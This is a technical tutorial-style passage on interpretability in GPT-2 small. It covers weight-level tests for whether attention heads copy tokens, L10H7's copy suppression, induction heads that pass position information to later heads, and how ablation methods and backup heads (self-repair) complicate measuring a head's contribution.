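The strongest evidence is for the route from L4H11 and L2H2 into the keys, and it comes from running the model rather than multiplying its weights. Much could well remain unexplained, because even in a small attention-only model, the simple account explained only 35% of the induction heads' effect on the loss, while a broader one explained 89%.

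## Which induction heads copy the token they attend to

In the toy account, an induction head that attends to B also raises B's logit. Evidence that a head does the matching doesn't show that it copies, because matching depends on the QK circuit and copying on the OV circuit. In GPT-2 small, for example, head L10H7 attends to tokens that the model is about to predict and makes them less likely.

### What the toy tests measure

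The test for toy transformers uses the table W_E W_OV W_U, where each token's row shows how attending to that token changes every logit. Students either count the rows whose largest entry is on the diagonal or check whether the table's eigenvalues are mostly positive.

The diagonal count treats each token separately and is strict. A head that attends to " car" and raises " cars" slightly more than " car" fails on that row, although most people would call this copying. Elhage and colleagues therefore mention a looser version, which counts the attended token as copied if it is among the k tokens whose logits rise most. Both versions ignore the size of the increase, so a head that raises the right logit by 0.02 can score as well as one that raises it by 20.

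The eigenvalue test examines the table's eigenvectors, which are combinations of tokens. Most have both positive and negative entries, for example positive for singular nouns and negative for plural ones. In that case, a positive eigenvalue means that attending to a singular noun raises the logits of singular nouns and lowers those of plurals. Elhage and colleagues report heads in slightly larger models that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms. Such a head could have many positive eigenvalues but rarely raise the logit of the attended word more than any other.

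For comparison, a random table should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Calculating the eigenvalues takes little compute despite the table's 2.5 billion entries, because at most 64 eigenvalues are nonzero, and these are also the eigenvalues of the 64 by 64 matrix W_O W_U W_E W_V.

The two tests are related because the eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum. They can still disagree about individual tokens, as in this table for a vocabulary of two:

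| | Effect on A's logit | Effect on B's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Attending to A | −1 | 2 |
| Attending to B | −3 | 4 |

This matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, so it passes the eigenvalue test perfectly. But attending to token A lowers A's logit and raises B's. A high share of positive eigenvalues shows that a head copies on average, but identifying which tokens it copies requires checking the matrix's diagonal.

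### Why the raw embedding can mislead

GPT-2 small has tied embeddings, so the raw table becomes W_E W_OV W_E^T. If a head writes back a fixed fraction c of whatever it reads, then W_OV = c I and the table is c W_E W_E^T. (A real head could do this in at most 64 dimensions, but the argument is the same.) The diagonal entries are c times the squared lengths of the embeddings, so they are all positive, and the table has no negative eigenvalues. Both properties would hold for any embeddings, even random ones.

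In a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a head that copies has to turn the vector for "the current token is Obama" into the vector for "the next token is Obama", and a strong diagonal is evidence that it learned to do so. With tied embeddings the two vectors are the same, so a strong diagonal is weaker evidence.

A head can also pass the test when it relays a prediction instead of copying the token it attends to. If earlier layers have begun to predict " Obama" at "Barack", the residual stream there has a component along the embedding of " Obama". A head that attends to "Barack" and writes back what it reads will raise the logit of " Obama", a token it has not attended to, even though its raw table would still show a clean diagonal.

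A head could also fail the raw test but copy well on real text. The token information that later layers use comes mainly from the first MLP's output, so the head could ignore W_E's directions and still copy. The residual stream contains both the embedding and the first MLP's output, and their effects add. If a token's embedding raises its own logit by 3 through some head and the first MLP's output lowers it by 2, the head raises it by 1, and neither table alone shows this net effect.

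For a head after layer 0, the table to start with is therefore

M̂ W'_OV W'_U

where M̂ is the extended embedding after LayerNorm's centering and scaling, and W'_U includes the gain of the final LayerNorm. The final division by σ doesn't affect the ranking within a row.

The final LayerNorm's bias needs more care because it can favour one token over another whatever the heads do. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook on the name task in GPT-2 small, notes that this bias raises the logit of " John" by 1 relative to " Mary", which multiplies the odds in favour of " John" by about 2.7. An analyst who passes each head's output separately through the complete final LayerNorm adds this preference to every head's effect.

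Like a value bias, the average row of M̂ contributes the same logits wherever the head attends, which can distort the ranking. If it raises " the" by 5, " the" may come first in most rows, ahead of diagonal entries that would otherwise rank highly. Subtracting each column's mean removes this constant and leaves the part that depends on the attended token.

The eigenvalue test still makes sense with M̂. The first MLP runs before a later head averages over its sources, so a head that divides its attention between tokens reads a mixture of rows. But neither test covers everything at an induction head's source position. A previous-token head has written information about A at B, and the induction head may move that too. The table M̂ W'_OV^prev W'_OV^ind W'_U shows how this information affects the logits. A strong positive diagonal would mean that the induction head also raises the logit of A,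 the token that has just occurred.

### The copy score on names

Wang and colleagues used a partly weight-level version of the copying test on the name task. For each name in a sample of sentences, they:

1. took the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP;
2. multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, as if the head put all its attention there;
3. applied the unembedding and the final LayerNorm;
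4. checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits.

A head's copy score is the share of 1,000 samples that pass. The three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

A given token would be among the top five of 50,257 by chance only 0.01% of the time, so an average near 20% would be far above chance. Such an average could mean that most heads copy names a little, or that a minority copy them very well. For example, if 25 of the 144 heads scored 100% and the rest scored zero, the average would be 17%. A new head's score should therefore be compared with the scores of individual heads, preferably in the same layer.

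The score also leaves out what the layers between the first MLP and the head add at the name's position (eight layers for a name mover in layer 9). Wang and colleagues also took a measurement on the running model. Across 500 examples, a name mover's attention to a name correlated at more than 0.81 with how far its output pointed towards that name's unembedding vector. Together, the results are good evidence that these heads copy names, though every name came from a list of 100 common English first names. They don't show whether the heads copy verbs or punctuation equally well.

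Wang and colleagues tested the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 only by running the model. On repeated blocks of random tokens, they took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of the token that should come next. Both heads were among the 20 largest contributors. This supports the view that the heads copy tokens other than names, but the measurement depends on both where a head attends and what it outputs, so a head that attends very reliably and copies only moderately well could score highly. They list a check of copying in the parameters among the tests they did not have time to run.

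A student could fill that gap with the table from the previous section. For each induction head, they would record each diagonal entry's rank in its row, counting from both the largest and the smallest value, then do the same for the other heads in the same layer. Adding up the tables of several induction heads, as in the toy exercise, would also be worthwhile.

Ranking from both ends matters because some heads lower the logits of the names they attend to. Looking only at the top of each row would misclassify these heads as ignoring names. L10H7 and L11H10 are two examples, which Wang and colleagues call negative name movers. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV matrix and repeated the test, these heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for the average head.

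Measures that discard the sign can't distinguish copying from suppression. Yamagiwa and colleagues, for example, label each head with the vocabulary tokens whose unembedding vectors lie closest to the 64 dimensions the head can write to. Those dimensions are the same whether the head adds a vector or subtracts it, so a copying head and a suppressing head could receive identical labels.

### L10H7 attends like an induction head and suppresses the token

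McDougall and colleagues asked what L10H7 does on ordinary text. Their answer, copy suppression, has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. L10H7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On a repeated random block, the same steps give L10H7 an induction attention pattern. At the second A, the induction heads in layers 5 to 7 have already raised the prediction of B. L10H7 attends to earlier occurrences of the predicted token, so it attends to the B right after the first A, where an induction head would also attend. The standard induction score would therefore count this attention as induction, although L10H7 matches the predicted token to its earlier occurrence rather than matching A to its earlier copy.

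This attention pattern is an inference from the mechanism, since McDougall and colleagues measured the head's effect on the output. On repeated random tokens, L10H7 had the highest negative induction score of any head in GPT-2 small, meaning that it most strongly suppressed the token that continued the pattern. It also ranked first for suppressing the copied name in the name task. McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour anti-induction, and other researchers had already found it in larger models.

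The weight tables built from the extended embedding explain both parts of this behavior. In the QK table, 95.7% of tokens matched their own prediction, and in the OV table, 84.7% were among the ten tokens suppressed most when the head attends to them. With a looser threshold, 98.86% of tokens were in the lowest 5% of the OV table, but this is weaker evidence because 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens. Most of the tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are function words, such as "of", "their" and "the".

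The OV result also shows why counting only first places can be too strict. In 42% of the position pairs examined in ordinary text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant of the attended one, such as a plural, a different capitalisation or the same word with a space in front. After attending to " prisons", for instance, L10H7 suppressed " prison" most. Copying heads could well boost a close variant more than the attended token, and a top-ten count allows for this.

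McDougall and colleagues tested whether copy suppression matters outside chosen examples. They replaced L10H7's effect with its average and collected the 5% of predictions that this affected most, which accounted for half of the head's total reduction in loss. In 80% of a sample of these predictions, a token from the text was among the model's top ten predictions when L10H7 ran, among the two tokens L10H7 attended to most, and among the ten tokens L10H7 lowered most.

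### How much of L10H7 this explains

They then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. They kept only the part of each source token's contribution to the head's output that points directly away from that token's unembedding vector. They also replaced the contributions of all but the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point with averages.

To measure the damage, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. With D_kept for the divergence between the normal predictions and those of the reduced head, and D_removed for the divergence when the head's direct effect is averaged out entirely,

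effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

The result on OpenWebText was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which sources it uses gave 95.2%. In the 1% of predictions where removing L10H7 mattered most, the reduced head preserved 88.1% of the effect.

The figure depends on the measure. Using the average change in loss instead of KL divergence gives 82%, but using the average size of the change, regardless of its direction, gives only 45%. L10H7 worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it, and the reduced head fails to reproduce many of the smaller changes.

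When applied separately, the restrictions on writing and on sources each preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 scored highest when both were applied, but its 76.9% should not be compared with zero, because part of it is effect that the procedure would preserve in any late head.

The percentage also doesn't come from the weights alone, because the reduced head keeps the attention pattern from the actual run. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the query along each source token's unembedding vector, they recovered 25%. Including related word forms and fitting a scale and an offset for every token raised this to 61%. The weights therefore establish which tokens L10H7 attends to and that it lowers their logits, but they are much less reliable for predicting how strongly it will respond in a given text.

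The result extends to other heads. On GPT-2 medium, the same QK test picked out two of the three heads that most strongly push the model away from the correct name. Campregher's *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* examines heads that promote a fact the model has learned over a false statement in the prompt. These heads appear to suppress copying in general, since strengthening them can suppress correct facts too.

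In induction, the final logit of B therefore combines opposing effects. If the induction heads raise it by 6 and L10H7 lowers it by 2, the net gain is 4. Someone who groups L10H7 with the induction heads because of its attention pattern would average two opposite effects.

### Induction heads whose output later heads read

A head with an induction pattern can also contribute to the model's answer without directly affecting the final logits. In the name task, the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". If they copied as induction heads do in toy models, they would raise the logit of "went" as the next word after the second "John". But a head directly affects only the logits at its own position, and the model chooses between "Mary" and "John" several words later, after "to". The induction heads can influence that choice only if another head moves their output to that later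 position.

The S-inhibition heads do this. They attend from "to" back to the second "John", read what earlier heads have written there, and steer the name movers away from the first "John". Wang and colleagues distinguished two things that this message could contain: the identity of the repeated name, and the position where it first occurred. They replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, in which the names were random, the first two names had changed places, or both. The table gives the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one:

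| Position in the message | Name in the message | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | Random | 2.45 |
| Reversed | Original | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Random | −1.96 |

Position is the more important part of the message. Changing the name causes a drop of about 1, while reversing the position causes a drop of about 4.5 and makes the model prefer the wrong name.

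To trace the source of the position information, they next replaced the outputs of the induction heads and duplicate-token heads together. Reversing the position information in these outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect. So in this task, the induction heads' output mainly gives later heads the position where the repeated name first appeared, and very little information about which token was there.

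That experiment changed both kinds of head at once, so it doesn't show how much the induction heads contribute. Removing heads from the 26-head circuit gives a better idea. Without its four induction heads, the circuit's logit difference fell from about 3.1 to 0.97. Restoring only L5H5 raised it to 2.12, and restoring only L6H9 raised it to 1.46. Both heads matter here, although they affect the answer through other heads.

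The copying table would miss this completely. It starts from token vectors and ends at the logits, whereas the S-inhibition heads receive position information through their values. A weight-level test has to change both ends:

P_ext W'_OV^ind W'_V^inh

Here P_ext is the extended position vectors, and W'_V^inh is the value weights of an S-inhibition head. The result has one row of 64 numbers per position. If the rows differ clearly between positions, the weights allow the induction head to pass position on. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads encode position. They found that adding words before the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before and 3.57 after), which suggests that the heads encode the distance between the two occurrences of the name rather than an absolute position. Even if the rows differ clearly, then, the analyst would still have to explain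 how the heads combine two positions into a distance.

Indirect effects may be common among induction heads, which are mostly in the middle layers of the model. McDougall and colleagues found that on ordinary text, every head in layers 0 to 8 except L8H10 has only a small direct effect on the loss. Wang and colleagues observed that even on repeated random tokens, most of the name movers and their backups, in layers 9 to 11, also write towards B. Some of these late heads may be responding to what the induction heads wrote earlier. If so, the induction heads contribute more to B's logit than their own OV tables suggest.

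Path patching can separate an induction head's direct effect on B's logit from its effect through later heads. The analyst replaces the head's output only in the input to the final LayerNorm, then only in the inputs to later heads, and compares how much B's logit changes. A head with a weak diagonal and a strong effect through later heads is part of the induction mechanism even though it doesn't copy the token directly to the output.

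## Ablating heads when other parts of the model respond

In the toy exercise, students confirm what they have read from the weights by ablating a head, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and running the model again. If a layer 1 head appears from its weights to copy, and ablating it raises the loss on the repeated half of a sequence, the result seems to confirm the reading. In GPT-2 small, the size of such a rise can be a badly wrong measure of the head's contribution, because later heads, MLPs and LayerNorm all respond to the ablation. A student could easily treat the rise as the head's contribution after doing the toy exercise, though this is an inference from the exercise and no source records it.

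### Why the toy result is easier to read

In the two-layer model, only the final LayerNorm and the unembedding come after a layer 1 head. Apart from a change in LayerNorm's scale, deleting the head therefore removes only its contribution to each logit, which is its direct effect. Deleting a layer 0 head can also change what the layer 1 heads do. For example, deleting the previous-token head raises the loss mostly because the induction heads can no longer find their match. Ablation measures the total of these direct and indirect effects.

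Unlike the toy model's layer 1 heads, every head in GPT-2 small has at least one later component that reads its output. Even the layer 11 heads are followed by an MLP, and L5H5 is followed by 72 heads and seven MLPs.

Measuring ablations by loss can also make heads seem to compensate for each other even when no other part of the model responds. Suppose two induction heads each raise B's logit by 10, and the other 50,256 tokens have a logit of 0. With both heads, the loss is almost zero. Deleting one raises it to 1.2, and deleting both raises it to 10.8, far more than the 2.4 obtained by adding the two separate ablations. The changes in B's logit do add up, since deleting each head lowers it by 10 and deleting both lowers it by 20. A logit, or a difference between two logits, is therefore a better measure of whether heads compensate for each other.

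Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the gap between the two effects:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This assumes the replacement output adds nothing to the logit, which is roughly true when that output comes from unrelated text.

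### What to put in the head's place

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation uses its output on one other text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation remove what varies across the reference texts and keep what is constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists a further option, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that minimises the model's loss.

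The reference texts determine what the ablation tests. Wang and colleagues did not average over sentences from the name task, because all of them repeat a name and the average would have preserved that information. For the same reason, a class testing induction heads should average over random tokens without a repeat.

Zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output, and later components may depend on the head's average output as if it were a bias. Wang and colleagues suggest this as a reason their zero-ablation results were noisy. For example, suppose a head adds an average of 2 to a neuron's input and the neuron's own bias is −2. On a text where other components add 1, mean ablation leaves the input at 1 and the output at 0.84. Zero ablation lowers the input to −1 and the output to −0.16, so the neuron nearly shuts off even if it never used the variation in the head's output between texts.

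Zero ablation can also give different results with the stored and folded weights, while mean and resample ablation give the same predictions with either.

Rushing and Nanda measured the effect on LayerNorm with L11H2 in Pythia-160M, a model of about GPT-2 small's size. On the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, they compared the final LayerNorm scale before and after ablation:

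| Ablation | Share of tokens on which the scale fell |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

LayerNorm divides by its scale, so a smaller scale amplifies everything left in the residual stream. Zero-ablating another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's own contribution to that logit had been positive. Only LayerNorm could have caused this, because Pythia's last MLP runs in parallel with the last attention layer and doesn't read its output. In GPT-2 small, zero-ablating L11H3 also changed the scale more than the other two ablation methods did, but for another head in that layer all three methods had similar effects.

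The damage can be much greater when an analyst removes most of a model at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that zeroing 71–95% of the connections between components left models of 410 million parameters or more with at most 0.5% accuracy, while mean ablation left accuracies of 14–68% across the models tested. This result matters for testing whole circuits but is only weak evidence about the effect of zeroing a single head.

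Mean ablation can push a head further than either prompt in a contrasting pair would. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place each replacement value on a scale where +1 is the component's normal value, −1 is its value on the other prompt and 0 is the midpoint. For the name movers L9H6 and L9H9, the median replacement value under mean ablation is very close to 0, but individual values fall outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of pairs for L9H6 and 8% for L9H9.

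### The backup name movers

The name movers L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0 have the largest positive direct effects in the name task. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three at once, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail.

They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the answer, this time with the name movers ablated. Heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They called eight of them backup name movers:

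- L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10 attend and write much like the original name movers.
- L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both.
- L11H2 prefers the first mention of the wrong name and copies it.
- L9H7 attends to the second mention of the wrong name.

The number eight depends partly on how the list was defined. It includes only heads that changed the logit difference by more than 2% and did not already belong to another group, which excludes some S-inhibition heads that also contributed after the ablation.

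The negative name movers changed too, lowering the right name's logit less than before. L10H7 even began to favour the right name. Copy suppression explains at least the smaller reduction in the logit, because L10H7 had less to suppress without the name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that, on their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again and held the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups do provide part of the compensation. That drop is only about half of the 1.11 the backups had gained, possibly because other heads also compensated when the backups were held fixed.

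It is uncertain why GPT-2 small has these backups. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout, which switches off random parts of a model during training and could have favored redundancy. Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also move names on ordinary text, when nothing is ablated. They speculate that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the first to respond signals to the others that the name has already been moved.

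### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda then looked beyond the name task, resample-ablating individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, mostly on a million tokens of general text. They found self-repair for many late heads. It was usually incomplete, so ablation still lowered the right token's logit on average. For the same head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original direct effect on another, where ablation improved the prediction.

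Part of the repair comes from neurons that had been counteracting the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A few neurons often accounted for a large share of the repair, but they were different neurons on different prompts.

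An invented example on the name task shows how these effects combine. The numbers are contributions to the right name's logit minus the wrong name's:

| | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated head | 1.5 | 0 |
| Suppressing head | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Backup head | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Everything else | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Total at the original LayerNorm scale | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Total at the actual LayerNorm scale | 4.0 | 3.47 |

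The last row assumes the scale shrinks enough to make every contribution 2% larger. The head's direct effect is 1.5, but ablating it lowers the total by only 0.53. The remaining 0.97 is self-repair, with 0.5 from the suppressing head, 0.4 from the backup head and 0.07 from LayerNorm.

LayerNorm's share depends on what one measures. With S and S′ for the scale before and after the ablation, and no other component responding,

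change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

The first term grows with the original logit, so if the correct name's own logit were 15 above the average token's, the same 2% would add 0.3 instead of less than 0.1.

Rushing and Nanda measured the correct token's logit relative to the average and found that LayerNorm repaired around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They limited each token's share to 0–100% because unrestricted shares gave extreme values. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They recommend treating the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise estimate.

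Ahmad and colleagues report a much smaller figure, at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements are true, so their figure does not replace the earlier estimate for GPT-2 small. They also measured the difference between the "true" and "false" logits, which LayerNorm changes less than it changes a large single logit. And they replaced values with those from a contrasting prompt, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, as deleting a head often does.

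### Do backups switch on or respond all along?

"Backup" suggests a head that waits for a failure. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the compensating components respond to the other head all the time, and that ablation only makes this visible. They varied a component's signal in steps along the scale from +1 to −1, writing λ for the position on it, and fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution:

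contribution = own + γλ

If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. A negative γ means that the component contributes more as the signal weakens. When the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 were varied together on the name task, seven of the ten testable later heads responded along a straight line, all with a negative γ. L11H10's response was clearly curved until L10H7 was varied along with the two name movers, which suggests that L11H10 reacts to them partly through L10H7.

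The backups contribute 0.57 before any ablation, which fits this account. So does the finding by Gong and colleagues that the backups' contribution grows step by step as more name movers are ablated. The two descriptions are compatible because a head with a negative γ can still contribute to the right answer in the intact model.

The evidence for a general law is weaker. Rushing and Nanda thought a single mechanism unlikely, and ten heads on one task are too few to settle the question. The points used to test each line lay between those used to fit it, so they show that the response is smooth but not necessarily linear. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that all ten heads pass under a different choice of reference values, though the predictions are less accurate.

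One of their results connects self-repair to the weights. The Q-composition score between the two name movers and a later head had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of that head's γ, while the scores for keys and values showed no such relationship. Name movers therefore seem to affect where later heads attend, as we would expect for L10H7, whose query responds to predicted tokens. The result is promising, but it rests on only ten heads and can't yet be used to predict repair from the weights.

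The amount of repair can also change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair of L9H9 increased steadily as a model trained further on the name task, then changed abruptly.

### Telling an unused head from a compensated one

A small ablation effect only shows that the model can do without the head on that text while everything else is free to respond. Several kinds of head produce this result:

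| Head | Direct effect | Measurement that reveals its role |
|---|---|---|
| Unused on this text | Small | None of those below finds an effect |
| Writes to the logits, and later components compensate | Large | Ablate it with later components frozen at their original outputs |
| Dormant backup | Small | Ablate it after removing the heads that it backs up |
| Feeds later heads, alongside another head with the same job | Small | Patch its path into the later heads, then ablate both heads together |

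The direct effect takes the least compute of these to measure, since it needs only one normal run. If it is large but the ablation effect is small, something is compensating for the ablation. Freezing every later component and LayerNorm's scale should restore the full direct effect, and the class can then unfreeze one component at a time to find what compensates. The path patching used by Wang and colleagues isn't enough because it doesn't freeze the MLPs, so they can still respond to the ablation.

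When a later component compensates for an ablated head, it may be replacing the head's contribution, or it may have been erasing that contribution all along. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) separates these cases with an equation in which the output is x plus a later component's response. If the response is always −x, the later component is erasing x, and the output is zero with or without it. If the response is zero until x is removed and then replaces it, x was contributing to the output, which stays at its normal value. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but the later component's output in the normal run distinguishes them, since it is −x in the first case and zero in the second.

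A small direct effect cannot show that a head is unused. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in every measurement of that head in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank candidates by how much the effect grows. On the name task, this identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single-head ablation. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the three main name movers, gave only 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to losing those name movers. Scoring all the heads took under six seconds on one GPU, so the test is practical for a class.

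The method needs a good guess about which heads to remove first. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced only small differences between the two, but a targeted search found subsets that produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many for a class to test.

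There is less evidence on self-repair in the induction circuit. Rushing and Nanda remark that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, but they describe this as anecdotal, and their measure covers only direct effects. Gong and colleagues tested their ranking against measured repair for four groups of heads, including induction heads on repeated tokens. The average rank correlation was only 0.12, so a head with a low score in their ranking could still contribute to repair.
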